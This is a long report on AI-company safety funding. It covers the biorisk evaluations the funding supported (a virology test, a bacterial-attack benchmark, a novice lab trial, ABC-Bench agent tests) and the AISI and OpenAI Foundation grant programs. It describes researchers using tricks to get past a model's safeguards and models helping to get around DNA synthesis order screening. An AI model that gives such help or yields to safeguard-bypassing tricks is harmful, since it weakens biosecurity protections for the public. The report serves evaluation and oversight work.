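The AI Safety Fund's best-known results are about biological weapons. With its support, SecureBio found that leading AI models could answer hard practical questions about virus research better than most virologists. The Fund also supported Nemesys Insights, which built a test of whether models would help someone plan a bacterial attack. The Forum also helped pay for a separate laboratory trial, in which beginners with AI were no more likely to finish the main sequence of tasks than beginners with only the internet. So few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

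### Two ways to measure danger

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, something seriously harmful. The most common kind is a benchmark, and building a good one takes several steps:

1. Experts write questions about skills that an attacker would need.
2. Other experts check the answers and remove anything unclear or too dangerous to share.
3. The researchers throw out questions that a quick web search would answer.
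4. Human experts take the test, so that there is something to compare the models with.
5. The researchers run each model several times, because its answers vary.

A company can then test each new model cheaply. Benchmarks are most useful for ruling out danger. If a model fails even when researchers have tried hard to get its best performance, it probably can't help an attacker much. A high score is harder to interpret, because it shows that the model has the knowledge but not that a beginner would ask the right questions, notice wrong answers, or have the manual skill to act on right ones.

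In an uplift study, researchers test people instead, ideally assigning them at random to work with or without AI. The usual measure is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = success rate with AI / success rate without AI

If 30% of people succeed with AI and 20% without it, the risk ratio is 1.5; a ratio of 1 means AI made no difference. Uplift studies come closer to answering the question people care about, but they are slow and expensive, and participants can practice only on harmless substitutes. Companies have often replaced the models tested by the time the results come out.

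Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argued that existing tests do not fully answer the strongest skeptics of the danger, who think the difficulty of physical work, rather than a lack of information, stops amateurs from making weapons. Answering them would probably take uplift studies in real laboratories. The company G42 makes the same distinction in its safety policy, which, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), treats benchmarks as preliminary and laboratory experiments with human participants as a more ambitious step.

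### SecureBio's virology test

SecureBio published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, in April 2025. Each of its 322 questions describes a practical problem in virus research, often with a photograph or microscope image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

The test's developers worked with 57 virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. SecureBio wrote in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* that it wanted questions about knowledge needed for competent laboratory work, with answers that other experts had checked and that were hard to find with a web search. It left out general laboratory methods and a small amount of material it considered too hazardous.

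The virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%, according to the forum post *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, even though they could use the internet and answered questions only in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the virologists on questions in each person's specialty. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%, TIME reported.

The score of 22% understates virologists' ability, because SecureBio deliberately looked for hard questions and because a virologist in a real laboratory could ask a colleague or run another experiment. o3 also got more than half of the questions wrong, and a beginner could waste weeks on a bad answer that an expert might notice. The results are good evidence that models have absorbed practical knowledge that is hard to find online, but weaker evidence about what an amateur could do with it.

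The models had also improved quickly. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025, running each one ten times per benchmark. The top score on the text-only VCT questions more than quadrupled over that period.

AI developers soon began to use SecureBio's questions in their safety reports. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a test of 350 virology questions from SecureBio that OpenAI had kept out of its models' training. Every model scored above the human average of 40%, and o3 remained the best. That human average is nearly twice the one for the original VCT, so the questions or the scoring must have differed, and the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) used the 101 VCT questions without images and found that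 its model scored about as well as human experts.

SecureBio has also used VCT to assess a model before its release, so the AI Safety Fund indirectly supported some of the prerelease testing that its grants could not pay for.

In December 2026, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* described OpenAI's newest model as highly capable across SecureBio's biology benchmarks, with some scores higher and others lower than earlier models'. VCT has probably become less informative as models have improved, because once the leading models outscore most experts, another ten points doesn't reveal much about how dangerous they are.

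### Nemesys's bacterial benchmark

Nemesys began by considering the attacker rather than the science. Its researchers thought existing benchmarks consisted of scattered questions about biology and neglected the non-biological parts of an attack, such as choosing a target or avoiding the police. They also thought test writers paid too little attention to unskilled attackers, who are more likely than governments to try an attack and have more to gain from a chatbot's help.

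In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) worked with ten biosecurity experts to divide a bacterial attack into nine categories. They broke these down into 27 elements and then 117 tasks. Seven experts and eight people with little or no technical background in biology then wrote 2,991 questions that an attacker might ask, and the team kept 1,361 of them.

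The next step was to turn this outline into prompts for a model. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) gathered more than 7,000 candidate prompts from a web-based writing exercise, red teaming and existing benchmarks. They removed duplicates and prompts easily answered with an ordinary search, which left 1,010.

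Nemesys treats a good answer to one of these prompts as a sign of uplift, because the model has supplied something a search engine would not. This is a reasonable inference, but nobody compared people working with the model to people working without it. A determined attacker might also get the answer from a book or an expert.

The prompts call for long answers and have no answer key, so people have to grade the answers. In the pilot, 15 experts in microbiology, biosecurity and covert operations rated the answers of an unnamed open-source model. The researchers used simple tricks to get around the model's safeguards, and it refused only 8.1% of the prompts. They would have expected a safe model to refuse most of them despite the tricks.

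Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, reported these ratings, with higher danger scores for answers that would do more harm if they became public:

| Rating | Average out of 10 | Answers scoring at least 6 | Answers scoring at least 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 7.32 | 87.7% | 62.8% |
| Completeness | 4.75 | 42.3% | 13.0% |
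| Danger | 3.43 | 17.8% | 5.0% |
| All three at once | | 10.0% | 1.0% |

The model was usually right but often left out too much for someone to carry out the task. The team combined the ratings into a score out of 100, which seems to work like this:

risk score = 5 × danger + (accuracy × completeness) / 2

The team then adjusted the score for how original the answer was, how likely a user was to accept it, and how often the model refused. An answer with average ratings would get about 35 before these adjustments, close to the reported average of 33. The paper prints a multiplication sign instead of the plus sign, but this must be a mistake, because with multiplication the same answer would score nearly 300.

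The model received an overall grade of B+ by a strict standard and A− by a looser one, and the researchers judged its risk to be relatively low. The grades are generous, since the model got an A for safety even though the experts gave almost 18% of its answers a danger score of 6 or more. The breakdown by category also contains an error. On one combined measure, the paper gives 47.6% of answers as worrying overall but between 76% and 94% in each of the nine categories, and the overall figure cannot be lower than the figure for every category. The overall figure is the one that fits the other ratings.

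The three papers came out in December 2025, six months after the Forum said they were awaiting an information hazard review. Nemesys published the outline of the framework but withheld the list of 117 tasks and the details of the last four categories, because a complete list could serve as a plan for an attack. It offered the full outline to people with an established record in AI safety.

*BioVeil MATRIX* (2026), a study of weaknesses in AI systems for biology, calls the framework an important step toward more realistic testing. But it criticizes the framework for having no explicit scale for how serious a misuse is, and uses an older multiple-choice benchmark for its own comparison. Nemesys's approach takes longer to mark than such a benchmark. A computer can mark a multiple-choice test in minutes, whereas each expert in the pilot had to rate between 200 and 400 long answers.

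Nemesys's researchers acknowledged that, to their knowledge, none of them had ever planned a biological attack, so a real attacker might think of something they had missed. Their work covered only bacteria and did not cover AI agents or specialized biology models. They recommended using their benchmark together with red teaming.

### Beginners in the laboratory

The AI Safety Fund does not appear to have paid for the laboratory trial. The paper's acknowledgments list grants from the Frontier Model Forum itself, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation, which is also a Fund donor. The Forum had likewise described the trial separately from the Fund's two benchmarks.

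For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before learning their group.

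The participants then had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks. Together the tasks resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks unconnected. Participants got goals and a stocked laboratory, but had to work out the methods themselves and choose the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

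The preregistered main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter of the rate without it or raising it to more than two and a half times that rate.

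The researchers had expected far more people to finish. They planned the trial around success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the success rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Hong and colleagues concluded that AI "did not substantially increase" completion, but a more cautious reading is that they did not detect an increase and could have missed a large one.

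Other results were more favorable to AI. In the cell-growing task, which had the most successes, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference, although comparing only those who stayed is less reliable than comparing everyone.

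The researchers also pooled the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 86% probability of some benefit. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones, so the same few people can put a group ahead at many steps. On balance, AI probably helped a little, more with starting and making progress than with finishing.

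### Why the benchmark and the trial differ

The trial's participants had access to o3, which had outscored most virologists on VCT. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. A video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument, which is hard to convey in text. In the task that required choosing DNA pieces and materials, AI also often recommended the wrong ones. Someone with experience might have caught these mistakes.

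Part of the gap may come from how people used AI. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could interpret images, and the group's faith in AI fell during the trial. But people who used AI more did not do noticeably better at growing cells, so encouraging them to use it more might not have helped.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on computer-based tasks. The researchers gave beginners eight sets of questions and problems related to biosecurity. Beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Those with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models often scored even higher when they worked alone, which suggests that the beginners' involvement lowered the scores.

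The two studies fit the skeptics' view that physical work is a real obstacle, at least for beginners using mid-2025 models, but they don't show that it will remain one. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since models and people's skill at using them are both improving, and attackers might connect AI to laboratory equipment.

SecureBio has already tried a modest version of this. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write the program for a laboratory robot that assembles DNA. A person set up the robot, told the model where the materials were, and passed on any error messages. The model's programs assembled harmless DNA correctly in all three attempts. A robot would not replace all the manual work in the Forum's trial, and the person helping the model worked in an equipped laboratory. But the experiment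 shows that a model can sometimes do the work itself instead of teaching a beginner to do it.

### SecureBio's tests of AI agents

ABC-Bench also includes three computer-based tests of what AI agents can do on their own: designing pieces of DNA, programming the robot, and getting around the checks that DNA companies use to spot dangerous orders. To get a human baseline, Liu and colleagues paid biologists who could program, and they spent 175 hours in total on the tasks. Every AI model that gave enough answers to score did better than the median biologist.

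| Task | Biologists' average score | Best AI score |
|---|---|---|
| Designing pieces of DNA | 33% | 100% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Getting around DNA order checks | 22% | 78% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) |
| Programming a laboratory robot | 20% | 100% (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) |

The comparison is unfair to the biologists, who had to write code for jobs they would normally do with specialized design software or by hand. Claude Opus 4.6 also refused at least half of the DNA design problems, so its perfect score covers only the ones it attempted.

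The AI Safety Fund's second grant to SecureBio is for testing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm, which sounds very much like ABC-Bench. But the ABC-Bench paper credits Sentinel Bio, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and unnamed "additional collaborator organizations," so it is unclear whether the AI Safety Fund contributed. The second grant probably did not pay for the original work, because Anthropic and OpenAI had used tasks from the benchmark by the summer of 2025, months before the Frontier Model Forum announced the second-round grants. The grant may have paid for later tests or additions.

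Other second-round projects include the University of Toronto's study of sanctions among AI agents and Apollo Research's "Building black box scheming monitors for Frontier AI agents." Many of these projects could run until about the end of 2026, so their final results may not be out yet.

### What the funders did with the findings

The VCT results, which TIME reported, were awkward for the companies behind the Fund because they showed that OpenAI's and Google's models could outdo most virologists at solving laboratory problems. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, one of the test's developers, told TIME that the results were a reason to be a "little nervous." There is no sign that the companies tried to hold the findings back, and the Forum went on to promote the test. The results also had some commercial upside, since drug companies could use the same troubleshooting ability that might help a terrorist.

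In ABC-Bench, Liu and colleagues found that the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models they tested refused every request to get around DNA order checks, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview seldom refused and had the highest score. Readers can't tell which company made the model in Nemesys's pilot, because the researchers kept its name secret. They had a good safety reason, since they did not want to direct attackers to a model that rarely refuses.

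The laboratory trial's main result was more convenient for the companies. The Forum had promised that an independent board would decide whether and when to release the result. Hong and colleagues disclosed that the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the board, and they thanked the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, as one of its members. They also thanked staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon for help with the study's design and operations. The funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

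The board was therefore less independent than the Forum had suggested, but the companies are unlikely to be responsible for the result. The researchers had registered the main outcome in advance, the judges did not know who had used AI, and the paper reports evidence both that AI helped and that it did not. The board's influence would have mattered more if the trial had found a large effect, because the board might then have had a security reason to keep the result secret.

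It is harder to show that the Fund's research changed what the companies did. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models after they had scored above the human average on SecureBio's virology questions. The release doesn't prove that OpenAI ignored the result, since it also ran other tests, including one that asked models to find mistakes in laboratory procedures, on which all the models did worse than experts. But a high virology score was evidently not enough to stop a release. Researchers and companies have not agreed on how much help to a beginner would be too much, so a company can report a worrying score without committing itself to act.

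The clearest case of SecureBio's testing changing a safeguard began on 26 October 2026, when OpenAI gave the organization early access to GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio tested a version without the separate filters that normally screen conversations about biology, to see whether the model itself would refuse dangerous requests. The model rarely refused to help get around DNA order checks, though earlier models had refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every time, and it released the model on 17 November.

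The change added a second layer of protection. Versions with all of the planned safeguards had refused the task throughout, so ordinary users probably would not have got this help anyway. The AI Safety Fund deserves only indirect credit, because SecureBio's work on DNA order checks, not VCT, exposed the problem. The Fund had supported SecureBio's earlier work, which may have helped persuade OpenAI to trust SecureBio with an unreleased model.

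## How do other company-backed safety grants divide money from control?

A company that funds outside research can keep some kinds of control and give up others. With the Fast Grants, OpenAI chose the projects, then asked for little more than short updates and published results. AISI, a government body, has since set up a larger program called the Alignment Project. Companies supply part of the money, but AISI and its reviewers choose the research, and recipients have to report their progress before they get paid.

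### Who pays for the Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies, investors and charities. Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences were among the first backers. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, when AISI named the first 60 projects. By then the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Google is the only one of the Forum's four founding companies not listed as a backer.

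If the whole £27 million went to those 60 projects, the average was £450,000, and OpenAI's share would pay for about 12 of them. The total is worth about $36 million, more than three and a half times the Fast Grants. It is also large compared with charitable spending. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight work in 2024.

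### How AISI chose 60 projects

Selection had four steps, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* and its *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025):

1. Applicants sent in a short form, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the timetable and planned outputs, and 200 on the budget.
2. AISI's "research sponsors," experts who would later advise the applicants, judged the forms on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use, and the team's ability to deliver. A proposal had to pass on all five.
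3. Each shortlisted applicant worked with a sponsor for three or four weeks to write a full proposal.
4. A panel that excluded the sponsors assessed the full proposals, and a selection board made the final decisions.

AISI kept sponsors off the panel so that they could not argue for proposals they had helped to write. But the first review rejected about seven in eight of the 800-odd applications before the panel saw any. The panel and board funded about three in five of the rest.

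The first review was also quick. Applications closed on 10 September 2025, and AISI planned to send results a week later. If it kept to that schedule and most applications arrived near the deadline, the sponsors had to judge about 160 every working day, more than OpenAI's timetable for the Fast Grants required. AISI's reviewers were only deciding whom to invite to the next stage, but a good idea explained badly in 500 words would have been rejected, and AISI gave rejected applicants no individual feedback.

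How much the companies could influence these choices depends partly on when they joined. OpenAI wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money did not affect selection and only let AISI fund more projects that had already passed review. The dates support this, since applications closed five months before OpenAI announced its contribution.

Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were backers from the start, and the UK AI Security Institute allowed each funder to review and score applications by its own criteria. It is unclear whether either company did so. At least one backer paid for particular projects directly. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI research institute, reported that two of its researchers' projects were funded through a program run by CIFAR, a Canadian research organization in the coalition. A company with a similar arrangement could decline to fund a project it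 disliked, but another backer might still fund it.

AISI also has an advisory board that guides the program's research focus. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists seven members, including Sydney Levine, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the grants. AISI had said it would consider conflicts of interest from the first review onward, and there is no sign that Bengio helped choose the winners. Still, limiting companies' role does not remove every conflict of interest in a field where the leading experts also run research groups.

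### What AISI and the funders can do after an award

Recipients own whatever they develop, but they must give the Alignment Project a free worldwide license to use it and to let others use it. AISI could therefore presumably let a company backer use a grantee's software without paying. This could matter to a small nonprofit that had hoped to sell a tool, though it hardly matters for a mathematical proof that anyone can read.

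Instead of a grant, companies that apply may get an investment in exchange for a share of the business. The investor then has a reason to care whether the research makes money, which is an odd incentive for alignment work that may have no customers.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) set looser publishing rules for the Alignment Project than one might expect from a public body. It told applicants that any restrictions would depend on the project and the source of its money, and that they should check with the funder before sharing results. OpenAI's summary of its terms for the Fast Grants listed no such restrictions, so a researcher who preferred the Alignment Project because a government ran it could end up with less freedom to publish. AISI could have prevented this by barring company backers from blocking or delaying papers except for security reasons.

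AISI also has much more control over the money once work has begun. It normally pays monthly, after the work is done and the recipient has reported on agreed milestones. If a recipient cannot finish and has no good reason, the funders can stop paying or ask for some of the money back. The agreement ends if the lead researcher moves to another university. Unlike OpenAI with the Fast Grants, AISI does not usually negotiate these terms.

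Such rules protect taxpayers from paying for work that doesn't get done. They are harder on small groups, because someone has to cover salaries until AISI pays. AISI allowed one advance payment in exceptional cases. It also offered to match independent researchers with an organization that could manage their grants.

### From economics to the theory of computation

OpenAI organized its call for the Fast Grants around safety problems, such as weak-to-strong generalization. *Our priority research areas*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), instead sorts its questions by academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, so that economists, for example, can go straight to the problems that need their expertise. AISI wanted this arrangement to widen the field, and it said in *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* that it had deliberately focused on areas it thought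 the AI safety community underrated.

One of these fields is computational complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem requires. Some of its researchers work on when a weak checker can verify answers from a much more powerful machine that might be lying. This is close to the problem of supervising a superhuman AI system, and debate draws on the same theory. Unlike experiments on today's models, a theorem could show that a supervision method works however clever the system is, but only if the theorem's assumptions hold for real AI systems.

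The economics project comes from Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT, and colleagues. They work on mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested people to act as the designer wants, and on information design, the study of what each person should know. Auction rules, for example, can make it worthwhile for bidders to reveal what they would really pay. Developers can decide what an AI system remembers, which they can't do with human bidders. A tester could ask a system the same question twice, erase its memory in between, and see whether the answers agree. The group plans to study how such choices about memory could shape a system's behavior.

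Other projects are about training. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights as it learns. Two training runs can produce models that do equally well on the training data but behave differently elsewhere, and it is hard to predict which model current optimizers will produce. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an optimizer whose behavior follows a known probability distribution. The project will test whether the optimizer works at a useful scale and whether researchers can use it to steer training toward better-behaved models.

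LawZero is building a system it calls Scientist AI. One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the exchange. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency (tendency to pursue its own goals) as possible, because a system without goals is less likely to deceive people.

Some of the work is closer to what OpenAI funded in 2024. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes a project led by John Duchi on what data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences, a basic question about RLHF. Benjamin Van Roy, also at Stanford, is developing a general mathematical model of how training could produce a dangerously misaligned system.

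OpenAI justified funding such varied research by arguing that companies are best placed to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders can pursue theoretical ideas that may not fit any company's plans. Those ideas would become especially valuable if today's methods stopped working on more capable models. This is a good argument for funding theorists. The arrangement is also comfortable for a company, because a theorist is much less likely than a tester to find something embarrassing about its product. The AI Safety Fund's grants for testing commercial models carry more of that risk.

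It is too early to judge the results, because AISI announced the awards only ten months ago and had recommended that projects last six months to two years. Grantees have begun to publish. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), for example, credits the Alignment Project and the charitable funder Coefficient Giving.

### No second round in 2026

When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) named the winners in February 2026, it said that applications for a second round would open that summer. But AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that applications are closed and that AISI is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026," though it expects to offer other academic grants.

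The UK AI Security Institute's earlier programs were smaller. Its *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 and offered up to £200,000 per project for research on AI safety and security. It also describes a program that chose 20 projects on risks to society's wider systems, such as hospitals and energy grids. These programs could support some of the same people, but neither focuses mainly on alignment.

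The delay is a problem for the researchers AISI wanted to attract. An economist who spends a year learning about alignment needs to know there will be more money when the first grant ends. The Fast Grants also appear to have stopped after one round. A government can run a fairer competition than a company but hasn't yet shown that it can offer steadier funding.

### The OpenAI Foundation's billions

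OpenAI's nonprofit could provide far more money. When OpenAI reorganized as a for-profit business in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and a stake of about a quarter. At the end of 2025 its interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion ($140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares), according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That makes it the largest American charity by assets, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) ("OpenAI Foundation becomes the largest US charity by assets") reported from a tax filing obtained by the New York Times.

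The OpenAI Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or 0.025% of the value of its stake. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* records $40.5 million in grants to 208 community organizations that December, which leaves only about $500,000 for everything else, including safety research. If OpenAI was still paying out a substantial part of the Fast Grants in 2025, the money probably came from the company rather than the Foundation.

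The Foundation's giving grew quickly in 2026. In about eight months it approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million dollars, 凤凰网 reported. These figures cover all its programs, including medical research and community support. The program most relevant to safety is AI Resilience, which OpenAI put under Wojciech Zaremba, a company cofounder.

Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* lists the program's four areas: preventing engineered pandemics, protecting important computer systems, making AI models safe, and studying how AI affects young people. The Foundation was already finalizing more than $130 million in grants, at least 13 times the size of the Fast Grants. It has since funded SecureBio's outbreak detection work. Over the longer term, it plans to spend a combined $25 billion on AI Resilience and medical research.

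The kind of research the Fast Grants funded falls under model safety, which covers independent testing, industry standards, and basic research on preventing or detecting safety problems. The amount of money that will go to model safety is uncertain. Zaremba wrote that OpenAI's early team thought the benefits of AI depended mainly on solving technical alignment, but that the Foundation now sees alignment as only one part of the problem. Alignment researchers will therefore compete for money with projects on protective equipment and indoor air cleaning, which can easily use tens of millions of dollars.

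The Foundation chooses its own grants, and because it controls the company, OpenAI's executives cannot simply order it to drop a recipient. But the two are hardly independent, since almost the same people sit on both boards and most of the Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's success. A 1% fall in the value of its stake would cost it about $1.7 billion, more than all the grants it approved in those eight months. The Foundation announced in September 2026 that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, had joined its board. His appointment should help it judge technical proposals, but it does not change the financial connection.

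The OpenAI Foundation is giving $50 million in unrestricted grants to 163 nonprofits, which can use any company's AI tools or none, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026). These groups provide local services, make art or report the news, so they are unlikely to publish a test that hurts OpenAI's sales. Giving safety researchers equally loose terms would be better evidence of independence.

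### Fellowships and access to models

OpenAI has also returned to funding individual researchers directly. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) describes a program for researchers, engineers and others outside the company that runs from September 2026 to February 2027. Fellows receive a stipend, technical support and access to OpenAI's models, and they study subjects such as robustness, privacy, oversight of AI agents and misuse prevention. Anthropic's Fellows Program also pays outside researchers to work on safety projects with company mentors.

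A fellowship gives a company more day-to-day influence than a grant does. A professor with a Fast Grant already had a job, a laboratory and students, while a fellow may depend on the company for income, computing and advice, and may hope to work there afterward. Fellowships are a better way to train researchers than to get independent criticism. Six months of help from people who build frontier models could teach a newcomer more than a year of working alone.

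OpenAI has accepted clearer limits on its influence in a smaller program. On 12 November 2026, it announced $2 million for a research network run by an international children's rights coalition (OpenAI, *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*). The research teams keep control of their conclusions and will publish negative or inconclusive findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026). A company could add the same promise to any safety grant for almost no extra money.

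For some research, access matters more than money. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, describes how the company lets four outside groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The groups work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes, conversations with employees and the timing of publication.

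Apollo's project for the AI Safety Fund doesn't need such access, because its monitors work without access to a model's internals. But no grant from the Fund or AISI could give Apollo the access it has at OpenAI, and OpenAI can decide whether to invite it back.

The table compares the grant programs and the fellowship. Where a program's terms are unclear, we assume in the table that whoever runs the program can stop the money.

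| Program | Who pays | Who chooses | Terms on results | Who can stop the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Grants | OpenAI and Eric Schmidt | OpenAI | Recipients expected to publish; no stated right for OpenAI to block papers | OpenAI, which planned light yearly reviews of some longer grants |
| AI Safety Fund | Four AI companies and philanthropic donors | Meridian at first; the Forum since it took over | Open access preferred, with limits on dangerous or private material | The Forum, previously Meridian |
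| Alignment Project | Governments, companies, investors and charities | AISI's reviewers and a selection board; funders may add their own scores | Recipients own their work but license it to the project for free; publication rules vary | The funders, after a formal review |
| OpenAI Foundation's AI Resilience program | The Foundation, whose wealth is mostly its stake in OpenAI | The Foundation | Unclear | The Foundation |
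| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | OpenAI | OpenAI | Unclear | OpenAI |

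## Did company money change which safety research got done?

OpenAI and the companies behind the AI Safety Fund clearly preferred some research agendas to others. Their money changed the field only if the grants made those agendas grow. The evidence of growth is patchy, and the evidence that the grants caused it is weaker. The grants most plausibly had an effect in small areas, such as weak-to-strong generalization and tests of whether AI models can help with biological weapons, where a few grants can pay for much of the work.

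### What the companies asked for and left out

OpenAI put weak-to-strong generalization, interpretability and scalable oversight at the top of its list, while the Frontier Model Forum wanted evaluations, red teaming and benchmarks. Both were largely asking outsiders for more of what companies already did. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 technical safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It put 31 papers under improving human feedback, a category that covers weak-to-strong generalization and debate, and 19 under interpretability. OpenAI's top three topics fall into these two categories, which made up about 63% of the companies' papers. Adding robustness, evaluations and honesty, which OpenAI also named, brings the total to 90%.

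The grants can't have caused this pattern, since OpenAI didn't plan to pay most winners until April 2024, near the end of the period. The companies' researchers probably thought these topics were promising, worked on them, and then invited others to join in through the grants.

Neither program invited abstract alignment theory, which uses mathematics and argument to work out how any very capable, goal-directed system would behave, usually without experiments on existing models. They also did not invite research on whether or how governments could pause AI development. Apart from the AI Safety Fund's interest in synthetic media, neither sought work on broader social harms such as biased decisions, misinformation and addictive chatbots.

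Technical grant programs don't usually cover research on pausing AI, whoever funds them, though a company that sells AI has an obvious reason not to pay for it. Open Philanthropy, which has no AI product to sell, made similar choices in an earlier $15.7 million program for alignment research on deep learning, the technique behind today's language models. Of the 23 recipients it named, 5 worked on interpretability, 7 on human feedback and 8 on truthful and honest AI. None of the program's headings covered pausing AI or social harms, and its focus on deep learning left little room for abstract theory.

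Universities have not studied social harms much more than companies have. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined 9,439 papers on generative AI by researchers at five large AI companies and six American universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-stakes problems such as misinformation, persuasion, and the use of AI in medicine and finance. The difference was clearer for research on ethics and bias, which was by then done mainly at universities. Strauss and colleagues blamed both commercial incentives and a philosophy that gives priority to unlikely catastrophes over everyday harms. Many charitable funders of AI safety share that priority, so replacing company money with theirs might not have helped. The McGovern Foundation, one of the AI Safety Fund's donors, helped pay for the study.

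OpenAI can also answer the charge that it shut out other subjects, because it told applicants it would consider many directions, "including but not limited to" the smaller topics it named. It seems to have meant this at least partly, since a coauthor of *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* credited one of its grants. Still, theorists could apply without being funded. Applicants knew what OpenAI wanted most, and its hurried reviewers would have had little time for an unfamiliar idea. At least four of the six known grants went to OpenAI's top three topics, though that is a small sample.

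### Whether the favored topics grew

Nobody appears to have counted the papers or grants on each agenda year by year using consistent categories. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists 34 papers on testing models' capabilities, 13 on how well they act on their own, and 6 on whether they have knowledge useful in biological or chemical weapons. Evaluation was evidently a busy area two years after the AI Safety Fund began, but these numbers don't show how much it had grown. The compilers also spent only about two hours on each entry.

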